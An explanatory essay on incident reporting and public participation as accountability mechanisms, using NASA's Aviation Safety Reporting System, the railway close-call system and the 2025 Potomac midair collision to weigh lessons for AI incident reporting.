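# Sharing errors and involving the public as ways to hold dangerous technologies accountable

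## The argument and its terms

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, so that other people can avoid them. Public participation means giving people outside the industry and its regulator a say over a technology. In the United States, airlines, nuclear plants, railways, dams, hospitals and drug makers all work under some form of incident reporting, and many researchers and officials now argue that companies building artificial intelligence (AI) should too.

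In the case for sharing errors, each step leads to the next. Someone notices an error and reports it. An analyst works out why it happened, the lesson goes to everyone with the same equipment or routine, and they make changes. Outsiders can then see whether all this happened and object if it did not.

Leape and Abookire (2005) give a hospital example in *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems*, written for the World Health Organization (WHO). Staff in an intensive care unit mistakenly connect an oxygen tube to an intravenous line, and air enters the patient's blood. The connectors look alike and the unit is dimly lit. If the hospital keeps the event to itself, it might order staff to label all tubing, which Leape and Abookire call a weak and cumbersome solution. If it reports the event to a body that collects such cases from many hospitals, analysts can see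 the pattern, and manufacturers could be required to make connectors that do not fit together.

Sharing errors is appealing largely because nobody has to know in advance what to look for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study for the state's governor, argues that reports of AI incidents can reveal new sources of risk before any regulator has thought to list them, and that companies bear reporting costs only when something happens.

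Leape and Abookire argue that the system for responding to reports matters more than the system for collecting them. Fifteen years later, WHO acknowledged in *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) that experience in health care had been disappointing. Hospitals had become fairly good at spotting trends and clusters of harm, but much less good at using them to reduce risk lastingly. The number of reports a system receives is therefore poor evidence that it works. An industry could also complete every step up to the repair in private, leaving outsiders unable to inspect its work or object to it.

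Public input has two separate justifications, which people tend to conflate. The first is that fairness gives those who bear a risk a claim to a say in whether and how others impose it on them, whatever they know about the engineering. The second is that they may notice what experts miss. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, gives an example in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Planners in Denver assumed that residents paying high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that those shopkeepers also gave credit, offered advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents agreed to drop the lessons and set up credit institutions. Leape and Abookire make a similar point about patients, who may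 be better placed than staff to see what goes wrong when one carer hands over to another.

Arnstein also documents a limit to the argument from knowledge. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them had answered without knowing what else was on offer. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that prepaid health insurance was a possibility.

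Popular versions of the argument often combine error sharing and public input without settling how much power the public gets. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* proposes a confidential database where AI professionals can raise concerns, as aviation staff can, and a separate one for feedback from users and other people affected by AI. The second database would give the public a place to send information, but the proposal leaves open who has to respond.

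### Incidents, near misses and blame

An incident is an event in which a technology caused harm or could have caused it. A near miss is an incident in which harm was possible but did not happen. Many official definitions differ from these. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use for AI. It finds that the European Union's AI Act counts only harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes "near harm" events. The World Health Organization (WHO) has changed its definition of a near miss. Under its 2005 guidelines, a patient who swallows the wrong pill and by luck is unharmed has had a near miss. Its 2020 glossary limits the term to incidents that never reached the patient, which excludes this case.

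Near misses supply most of the evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Near misses are also easier to admit, since there is no victim and the person who caught the error may even deserve praise. But their value for preventing disasters depends on the assumption that near misses and real accidents have the same underlying causes. Leape and Abookire note that nobody has proved this.

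When an error harms someone, fear discourages staff from reporting it. The usual remedy is a *just culture*, a workplace rule that punishes recklessness and deliberate violations but not honest errors. WHO describes a similar ideal, with blame-free reporting and with discipline or prosecution only in rare cases. The reasoning is that most errors by conscientious staff come from badly designed systems. Punishing a nurse for such an error leaves the bad design in place and teaches everyone else on the ward to keep quiet.

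A just culture is much less than an amnesty, because someone still has to decide which errors were honest. A worker who distrusts that person has much the same reason to stay silent as before.

### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" loosely, often as praise for organisations that seem open and fair. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens separates this virtue from accountability as a mechanism, which is the useful sense for comparing institutions. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines the mechanism as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an inspectorate or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

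A company that publishes its accident figures is transparent, but it is not accountable in this sense unless a particular forum examines them. Consulting neighbours before building something is participation rather than accountability, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include the last element, possible consequences. Bovens keeps it because without it the actor is only supplying information. The forum need not punish anyone, but it, or someone it reports to, must be able to.

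Bovens counts many things as consequences, including fines, prosecutions and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Criticism from an ombudsman who can do nothing else may also count, since parliament can act on it. This definition is so broad that a bad week in the press and the loss of an operating licence are both accountability, although only losing the licence will stop a dangerous plant from running.

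Bovens also discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome in a large organisation that outsiders can rarely tell who did what. A forum may therefore hold the organisation itself to account. This suggests a way to protect the worker while the firm answers for the result. Bovens also argues that accountability can help organisations learn, because the threat of sanctions motivates them to find better ways of working.

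### Why learning and accountability pull apart

Wei and Heim are less hopeful about combining the two. To advise on AI, they reviewed reporting in nine American industries and divided the design of a reporting system into seven choices.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
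| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss, harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open to all, confidential (only trusted people know the reporter), or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing with trusted parties, publication, audit, regulatory action |

A hazard here is a dangerous property of a system, such as an AI model's ability to help with an attack. It becomes a hazardous situation once the system is in a setting where that property could cause harm.

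The goal in the first row affects nearly all the others, as an invented example shows. A night operator at a waterworks misplaces a decimal point and enters ten times the intended chlorine dose. A colleague notices and corrects the error twenty minutes later, and nobody falls ill. The control screen gave no warning, and the operator knows of two earlier slips of the same kind.

Suppose the report goes to an inspectorate that can fine the company. The company writes it with a lawyer's help, giving the dose, the duration and the correction. It blames human error and says it has retrained the operator, but leaves out the two earlier slips. If the overdose fell just short of the legal reporting threshold, the company files no report. Still, the inspectorate can demand the logs, question the managers, order a repair and tell the town what was in its water.

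Now suppose the report goes to a research institute that cannot punish anyone and has promised not to reveal the operator's name. She writes the report herself and includes her earlier mistakes. The institute finds nine similar accounts from waterworks with the same screen and sends a warning to every plant that uses it. But it cannot make a plant replace the screen or penalize a manager who ignores the warning, and because it removes names and places, the town never learns what happened.

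Merging the two bodies would not combine their strengths, because an operator who knows that the inspectorate will read her account has every reason to write it to protect herself legally.

Wei and Heim argue that this is why few systems serve both learning and accountability. A learning system needs voluntary, protected reports of small events, preferably sent to a body with no power over the sender. The standard model is American aviation's confidential reporting system, which is run by NASA rather than the regulator. An accountability system usually needs mandatory reports of serious harm, sent to somebody who can act on them. Shifting the burden of reporting from workers to firms does not remove the difficulty, because firms fear lawsuits and competitors much as workers fear dismissal.

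Wei and Heim's survey cannot establish that systems combining the two aims are rare, because they sorted each system under one aim or the other and had no category for a mixture. The claim relies on earlier work, including Leape and Abookire's guidelines, which make the weaker claim that a single system can balance both aims, though most favour one. There is also some evidence that the threat of consequences works. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because firms became more careful. Firms could have done so to avoid having to file a report, without learning anything from one another's reports.

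The common response is to set up two reporting channels. Leape and Abookire describe one such arrangement in the Netherlands as of 2005, where hospitals had to tell the health inspectorate about events that killed or permanently impaired a patient, and reported other events voluntarily. Separating the channels lets each do its job, but it also means that the people who know most about a danger may be reporting to the body least able to act on it.

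### How much say the public gets

"Involving the public" can mean anything from handing out a leaflet to granting a veto. Arnstein's ladder ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the outcome. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use the appearance of participation to win support or to correct the participants' attitudes. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein groups as tokenism because citizens may be informed, heard or allowed to advise, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which citizens negotiate over decisions, hold most of the votes or run the programme.

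Two episodes from Model Cities show the difference between consultation and partnership. In New Haven, officials told a crowded and mostly hostile meeting that the meeting was itself an example of participation in planning, then called for a show of hands for and against a health clinic. In Philadelphia, angry residents rewrote the participation section of the city's grant application. Their council got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until the residents' council had reviewed it and settled any differences. Arnstein found significant power-sharing in only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities, and in all but one of those it came from citizens' demands rather than the city's initiative.

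Arnstein admits that the ladder is a simplification, that real life might have 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc. The ladder also measures only power. The Denver residents who corrected the planners changed the programme through a consultation, one of the rungs that Arnstein calls tokenism. So the argument from knowledge can succeed fairly low on the ladder, provided that officials listen. The argument from fairness requires a higher rung, because having a say means little if officials may ignore it at will.

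### Five questions for every case

Five questions make a citizens' board comparable with an accident database:

1. Who reports? The worker who made the error, the company and the person it hurt will each leave different things out.
2. To whom do they report: a regulator, a neutral body, the rest of the industry, or everybody?
3. With what protection? The promise might cover the reporter's name, the reporter's job or the use of the report in court, and it may have exceptions.
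4. Who learns from it? The lesson may stay inside one firm, or reach everyone with the same equipment, or reach the people at risk.
5. Who can impose consequences, and on whom? A body that can only publish its disapproval is in a very different position from one that can shut a plant.

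## The Aviation Safety Reporting System, 1976 to 2026

On 1 December 1974 bad weather forced Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, to divert to Dulles in Virginia. The aircraft was still 44 miles from Dulles when a controller cleared it for the approach. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. On the way down he noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that area, but the crew discussed this and decided the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

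According to *Boeing 727-231*, an account of the Flight 514 crash by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pilots and controllers understood "cleared for the approach" differently. The crew expected a controller to give them a minimum altitude if high ground lay ahead. The controller thought the flight was navigating for itself and was therefore responsible for staying clear of the ground.

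Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, which had just begun to accept error reports from pilots without punishing them, and the airline warned its other crews. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of the reporting system's newsletter, gives the usual explanation that the warning stayed inside United because nobody had a way to pass it to other airlines.

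United did tell the FAA that the wording confused its crews, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system, says in the article that the FAA did not know what to do with the information. United's safety staff also contacted the control tower at Dulles and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance only when aircraft were about 30 miles out. TWA itself had written to the FAA in 1970, calling the ambiguity potentially disastrous. A better way of sharing errors might well have saved Flight 514, because its crew would have heard about United's escape. But the FAA had already heard about the problem several times and had not solved it.

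The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the FAA, investigates accidents. It decides on a probable cause, publishes its findings and makes recommendations, but it cannot write rules or punish anyone. The NTSB gave the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause of the crash. It listed several contributing factors, including the FAA's failure to clear up a confusion it had known about for years. The FAA then changed its approach procedures, required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots of rising ground, and set up a system for reporting incidents.

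### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself. It opened a programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA. The airline pilots' union told the agency that if it wanted a reporting system, somebody else would have to receive the reports.

Pilots had reasons to distrust the FAA. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA scheme that collected reports of near midair collisions from 1968 to 1971. The FAA promised immunity to those who reported, but withdrew the promise after about a year. It then received so few reports that it ended the scheme. Many contributors also believed that the FAA had manipulated their data or left some of it out.

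NASA researches aviation as well as space, and a group at its Ames Research Center in California was already studying human error in flight. NASA also had no power to take away a pilot's licence. Under its agreement with the FAA, NASA receives and analyses the reports, while the FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

To win over the unions and owners' associations, the FAA also agreed to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. The FAA notes that aircraft types stayed out until 1995, and NASA still removes company names. This reassured the people whose reports the system needed, but it also prevented passengers from using the reports to find out which airline had the most trouble.

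### What happens to a report

Suppose a first officer enters the wrong altitude into the autopilot and the aircraft descends 600 feet too far before the captain notices. No other aircraft is near. The first officer reports the mistake to NASA in writing, admitting that she was tired and had misheard the controller.

Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a set of slides by the system's director, gives the terms on which she does so. The FAA promises not to use her report, or anything derived from it, to take action against her, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn of her error in another way, for instance from radar. In that case it can record that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

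- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event was not a crime or an accident, and did not show that she is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the event, or of the date when she knew or should have known about the violation.

Neither promise binds her employer. Her protection there is that the airline does not learn from NASA who wrote the report.

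At least two analysts read the account within three days, looking first for anything that needs urgent attention. The senior analysts are pilots, controllers, dispatchers and mechanics with more than 30 years' experience each. If something is unclear, the analysts may telephone her using the name and number on a strip at the top of the form. Once they have what they need, they detach the strip and post it back to her. It is her proof that she filed, and NASA keeps no other record of who she is. They also remove identifying details from the text, make the date less precise and, where necessary, replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". If the captain has reported the same event, they match the two accounts.

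The system does not cover accidents or crimes. In the system's early years, NASA passed any report of one to the NTSB or the Justice Department with the reporter's name still on it. On the current form, NASA tells people not to submit such reports.

If the analysts see a hazard, NASA sends an alert message to whoever has the authority to remove it, such as the FAA or an airport. An alert describes the problem without recommending a remedy, and the recipient decides what to do. Very few reports lead to an alert. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. About 7% of all reports, by AOPA's count, go into a database that anyone can search, and the monthly newsletter *Callback* prints extracts for pilots to learn from.

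Eisenbraun gives an early example of the system working as its designers hoped. On a moonless night, a pilot approaching Las Vegas by sight was told he could descend to 3,500 feet. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before the controller told him it was 4,800. His report was the second of this kind from the area. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there before anyone died. The danger closely resembled the one that had killed the people on Flight 514.

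Alerts sometimes reach people outside aviation. Pilots over the California desert reported blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant that the FAA had approved. NASA issued an alert, the matter reached the state's energy commission, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors.

### The dispute over "blanket immunity"

The FAA originally promised wider immunity than it does today. If anyone involved in an incident reported it within five days, the FAA waived punishment for everyone involved. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish this "blanket immunity" while continuing to protect reporters' names. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said.

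Bond had figures to support him. The FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and the immunity rule stopped another 116. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Bond also argued that losing the system would not matter much, since the FAA already knew about most of the problems the system identified. This argument was weak because the FAA had known about the confusion over approach clearances for years before Flight 514.

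The airlines, unions and pilots' associations opposed him. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, reviewed the blocked cases and found that the agency could blame the immunity rule for only some of them. In 28%, the FAA had not asked NASA within the permitted 45 days whether anyone had filed a report, and another 40% involved deficiencies in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. The chairman of the system's advisory committee cited a sample of about 3,300 FAA enquiries to NASA, of which only 175 matched a report. In 21 of those, the FAA could still have taken action because the immunity rule did not apply. Opponents also pointed to the earlier near-collision scheme, which had collapsed once the FAA withdrew immunity.

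The two sides settled later that year on roughly the present rules. The waiver covers only the person who files the report, and only if that person has a clean record. The FAA can still finish its investigation and record a violation, which will count against the pilot in a later case. In return, the ban on using reports as evidence became a federal regulation.

Eisenbraun expected that some people might now stop reporting, particularly those who already had a violation on their record. If any did, the loss was too small to stop the system's growth. Reports rose from a little over 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to 94,302 in 2017. Traffic also grew and filing became easier, so these figures cannot show how many more reports the wider promise would have brought in. Still, the growth shows that a confidential system can thrive without immunity for everyone involved.

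It is harder to say how much the remaining immunity matters. AOPA calls it a myth that most people file reports to protect themselves, and notes that about 42% of reports are unrelated to rule violations. But the other 58% or so may be related to them.

### Fifty years of results

By its fiftieth anniversary in April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. AOPA says that the system has never revealed a reporter's identity. Air traffic controllers supplied nearly half of the reports in the 1970s but only 3% in February 2026, when more than half came from airline and air-taxi pilots. Controllers may be reporting through other programmes instead. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the FAA for different groups of aviation staff, including controllers.

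NASA credits the system with contributing to several changes in how crews work. One is crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question one another's decisions. Another is the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential talk and tasks during critical stages of flight. A third is the renaming of the "pilot not flying" as the "pilot monitoring", to make it clear that this person has work to do. NASA also says that collision-avoidance equipment had its origins in ASRS.

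Most of these are NASA's own claims to shared credit. The wording of approach clearances shows how hard that credit is to divide. Controllers now give pilots an altitude to maintain when clearing them for an approach. AOPA credits ASRS with helping to show the need for this, while the FAA lists the same change among those that followed the NTSB's recommendations on Flight 514. Both accounts may be right, but an investigation with names, wreckage and cockpit recordings would have exposed the problem even if no pilot had written to NASA.

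NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports does not help, because it depends on how willing people are to file as well as on how often things go wrong. The FAA warns that the reports are mostly unverified and cover only a portion of similar events, so analysts should generally not use them to measure trends. The reports are good for finding hazards, but this is a more modest use than the system's founders had in mind, since they regarded spotting trends as one of its greatest strengths.

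Flying also became safer for reasons that had little to do with ASRS. The FAA regards the ground-warning device as the most significant result of the Flight 514 crash. Early versions measured how fast the ground was approaching, and later ones compare the aircraft's position with a map of the world's terrain. According to the FAA, these devices helped to cut the rate at which crews flew working aircraft into the ground from one in every three million flights to less than one in 20 million. A crew that misunderstood its clearance today would probably get a warning in time to climb, even if no one had reported the same mistake before.

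No study appears to have separated the effect of ASRS from all this. The nearest thing to a test is a study of how airlines respond to near misses in general, by Robin Dillon-Merrill of Georgetown University and two colleagues. It found that airlines learn mostly from incidents that remind them of a past accident, according to *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, a blog post by the consultancy Aerossurance. Other near misses can have the opposite effect, because people who took a risk and got away with it may conclude that it was acceptable. If that is right, a system for collecting near misses is least likely to change behaviour where the danger is new, which is where its advocates expect the most from it.

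The same post quotes Charles Billings, one of the NASA researchers who created ASRS. Writing for a medical audience in 1998, he doubted that under-reporting was the critical problem. He argued that organisations often have plenty of signs that something is wrong but lack agreement on how strong a sign must be before they act. The 2025 midair collision near Washington raised the same issue.

The case for ASRS therefore rests on particular hazards that people can trace from a report to a repair, such as the altitudes at Las Vegas, and on aviation workers' willingness to keep using it. This is good evidence that the system finds problems, but little evidence of how much safer it has made flying. ASRS is not an accountability or enforcement system, as Hooey states outright. The FAA can impose penalties, and the NTSB can publicly criticise the FAA, but both have to rely on other evidence.

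### The railway copy

Other industries have copied ASRS, and people now propose a version for AI. The closest copy is the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for American railways, because NASA runs it too. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, began it as a pilot in 2007 and expanded it in 2014. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a study by Congress's audit office, compares the two systems and identifies a difference that later proved important.

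| | ASRS | C3RS |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Staff covered by an agreement between their railway, the FRA and usually a union |
| Who receives the report | NASA | NASA, which passes it on without names to a review team of managers, workers and an FRA inspector |
| What protects the reporter | The FAA waives some penalties | The railway waives discipline and the FRA waives enforcement, on terms set for each railway |
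| Who learns from it | The whole industry, and the public through a database | Mainly the railway concerned, though the database has been public since 2021 |
| Who decides on a remedy | Whoever receives the alert | The railway's managers |

Pilots can report to NASA without their airline's approval, but train drivers can use C3RS only if their employer has joined. Employers that join give up some of their power to discipline staff.

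By August 2022, only 23 of the country's nearly 800 railways had joined the system, covering about 23% of eligible workers. Most were passenger lines or small freight lines. None of the seven largest freight companies, which employ 88% of all railway workers, had joined. GAO asked 14 railways outside the system for their reasons. Ten, including all seven large freight companies, said they already had their own reporting systems. Six were uneasy about the limits on discipline, and three of them feared that workers would file reports just to escape punishment. Five complained of delay, because NASA holds each report for at least 30 days to protect the writer's identity. Five doubted that the system was confidential. One small line said it had so few employees and incidents that everyone would know who had filed a report.

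Some of these objections are reasonable. A company that can repair a faulty signal this week has little use for a report that arrives next month. But a company's own system keeps the lesson inside the company, as United's did in 1974. C3RS was not much better at spreading lessons. GAO found that most C3RS newsletters were not on either agency's website and that railways outside the system heard little about repairs that had worked.

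Some reports also lacked detail. One consisted only of the words "I was speeding", which gave the review team no useful information. Another railway had received five reports in about three years.

In February 2023 a freight train derailed in eastern Ohio and released toxic gases. The next month all the large freight companies promised to join C3RS. Two and a half years later none had fully done so, according to Kelley (2025), reporting for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism. Norfolk Southern and BNSF had started partial trials. The companies called the system cumbersome and no better than their own. The FRA had set up a working group to find a way to bring in the whole industry, but shut it down in March 2025, according to the train drivers' union, BLET. A member of the group from the Rail Passengers Association wrote that the companies had insisted from the first meeting, without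 evidence, that C3RS would shield "problem employees". Bond had made a similar complaint about pilots in 1979, but he settled for a narrower promise, whereas the freight companies could stay out.

Membership has hardly changed since. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads*, updated on 24 August 2026, has 21 entries. Counted the same way, the earlier figure would have been 18; it was given as 23 because one holding company was counted as six railways. Norfolk Southern is listed only as a pilot, and BNSF is not listed.

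The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial of C3RS at three terminals of a large, unnamed freight company. The trial was initially limited to a year. Review-team members said workers doubted the promises of confidentiality and protection from discipline. The team members suspected that the short trial had increased this doubt, because the company had dropped earlier safety schemes after a year. Many reports had too little detail to analyze easily.

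Each terminal had its own review team, whose members knew the local tracks and so could often work out what a sparse report meant. But the teams seldom considered whether a problem might exist elsewhere. One team discovered that outdated terminology was creating a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not proposed changing the terminology there.

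## The 2025 midair collision near Washington: warnings recorded but not acted on

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying at about 278 feet along Route 4, a path the FAA had charted beside the river's east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet. The jet was descending across the same stretch of water towards runway 33. Even a helicopter at the ceiling and directly over the bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing airliner, according to the NTSB's final accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

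The FAA had not designed its helicopter routes to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Controllers were responsible for that, but at Reagan National they usually passed the job to helicopter crews through visual separation, in which a crew confirms that it can see the other aircraft and agrees to avoid it. The Black Hawk's crew agreed to do so twice, the second time about 15 seconds before the collision, but neither crew saw the other aircraft in time.

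Two airlines had told the FAA about the danger before Flight 514 hit Mount Weather in 1974. Before the 2025 collision, the FAA had years of radar data, reports from pilots and controllers, and a proposal from its own staff to move the route.

### What the FAA had on file

After the collision, analysts reviewed radar data from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. A helicopter crew using visual separation could come within the wider limits without breaking any rule, so the larger count overstates the danger. But the FAA had not routinely been counting such encounters.

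People had also been reporting close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, and the NTSB gathered each reporting system's count of them. A national programme that pools safety data from airlines and the FAA supplied the first three figures below, and the Army reviewed its own reports.

| System | Who files | Period searched | Close calls found | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
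| Airlines' voluntary programmes | Pilots | 2020–2024 | 85 | Airlines and the national data programme |
| FAA voluntary programme | Controllers | 2011–2023 | 26 | FAA and the national data programme |
| FAA mandatory reports | Controllers | 2013–2024 | 90 | FAA and the national data programme |
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | 1988–2024 | 33 | The public |
| Army near-miss reports | Army personnel | 2019–2025 | 0 | The Army |

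Some of these reports may describe the same event. Even so, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy testified to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that reported close calls averaged more than one a month in the four years before the collision.

ASRS, the confidential reporting system that NASA runs, had collected pilots' warnings before the collision, and anyone could have looked them up. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported passing roughly 300 feet above a helicopter on the way into Reagan National, with no warning from the controller. The pilot suggested better separation between the river approach and the helicopters below it. Another pilot had described swerving around a helicopter about 400 feet above the ground, and blamed confusion over where aircraft should be when circling to runway 33.

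The other voluntary reports were much harder to access. Even the NTSB got only summaries with the identifying details removed, which the FAA had produced with an AI model that sorts reports by theme. Protecting reporters thus kept the investigators of a fatal accident from reading the warnings themselves, a drawback that people who recommend such protection rarely mention.

### Where each warning stopped

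In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Tower controllers formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the runway 33 approach. One member said the proposal went to the tower's manager and that he knew of no action or formal reply. Another recalled hearing that the route had to stay for "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not obtain any record of the requests or of any answers, so this account of them relies on memory.

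The group then made a more modest request, asking for three "hotspots" identified from automated radar alerts to be marked on the helicopter chart. One was the place where the two aircraft later collided. The FAA's chart office received the request in 2023, along with boundary changes prompted by complaints about helicopter noise. It made the boundary changes but left out the hotspots, because in FAA usage a hotspot is a place on the ground and the chart's specification did not allow for them. Several Army pilots told investigators that they thought Route 4's ceiling kept them clear of airliners. Marking the hotspots would not have moved the route, but it might have corrected that dangerous belief.

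Also in 2023, the facility that lines up aircraft for the airport asked for fewer arrivals per hour. Its manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political". The tower often received aircraft too close together and made room by switching some to runway 33, as it did on the night of the collision.

The FAA's automated tool flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Homendy testified that the staff who reviewed them classed none as a near collision. The reviewers were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, which misses much of the danger when the rules allow aircraft to pass very close together. They also did not normally look for a pilot's account of the same event.

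National monitoring also missed the hazard that killed 67 people. One common measure of collision risk is how often an airliner's collision-avoidance system orders the pilot to climb or descend. Reagan National ranked 114th of 257 airports on that measure, with a rate well below the national average. But the system does not issue these orders to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms near the ground. An airliner crossing Route 4 on its way to runway 33 was well below that height, so the measure could not detect the risk there.

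A report has no effect unless someone has the duty, the time and the authority to act on it. The controllers understood the danger but could not redraw the route. The chart office could have changed the chart, but treated the request as a question of format. The FAA's regional directors came closest to having all three, since they had to approve helicopter routes and review them every year. The FAA could not show that anyone had done those reviews for Washington. Even a written duty was not enough, apparently because nobody had been asking to see the reviews.

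The tower's controllers had recognised the danger before the collision and had asked the FAA to print it on a map. If they had not, it would be fair to say that the 90 mandatory reports stand out only in hindsight, since they came from more than 172,000 reports about the airport's airspace, and most collections that large contain something that later looks like a warning.

### The Army and the fear of speaking up

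When a helicopter set off an airliner's collision alarm, the FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's crew, who might never find out. One civilian operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had been triggering alarms, which suggests that the information was worth passing on. In 2021, Congress's audit office recommended a way for the FAA and Washington's helicopter operators to exchange information about noise. The Department of Transportation agreed, but at the time of the collision there was still no formal process for sharing information about traffic conflicts.

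The Army did not belong to the national data programme, did not routinely use even the data the FAA published, and did not monitor how its own helicopters flew. Of 523 helicopter flights along the relevant part of Route 4 in the 13 months up to the collision, 260 went above the ceiling at some point. Defense Department policy required a monitoring programme that could have detected this, but an Army official testified that nobody had funded it. Until shortly before the collision, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

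The NTSB's analysis of safety culture complicates the usual argument for protecting people who report hazards. Army pilots said they felt comfortable raising concerns, and investigators found little sign that anyone punished them for it. Yet the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports on any subject in the year before the collision, and they gave investigators no reason. Removing the fear of punishment evidently does not lead people to file reports if doing so is a chore or seems pointless.

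The evidence from the FAA is mixed. Tower controllers said they were comfortable with the voluntary programme and filed about 40 reports a year. But some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues and would talk to investigators only because they had retired or soon would. One of them, who had worked on quality control at the tower from 2018 to 2022, said that aircraft often came closer together than the rules allowed, that most of these events went unreported, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". She said she raised her concerns repeatedly, suffered retaliation and eventually left for another job in the agency.

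The NTSB concluded that managers in the FAA's air traffic branch had failed to encourage open communication or a just culture. At the public hearing, the board had to seat FAA managers away from their subordinates because it worried that the managers' presence was influencing the answers. Homendy told senators that she had made everyone promise not to retaliate against witnesses, but that retaliation happened anyway, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year's DCA crash* (2026).

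### The verdict and the FAA's response

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in its probable cause. It cites the agency for putting a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, failing to review its routes and data regularly, and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also cites the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. Other causes include the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the airplane, an overloaded tower team, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of how far their altimeters could be off. The NTSB lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor.

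*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026) reports that the board approved 74 findings. The later *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) reports 75. Both give 50 recommendations, of which 33 went to the FAA and eight to the Army.

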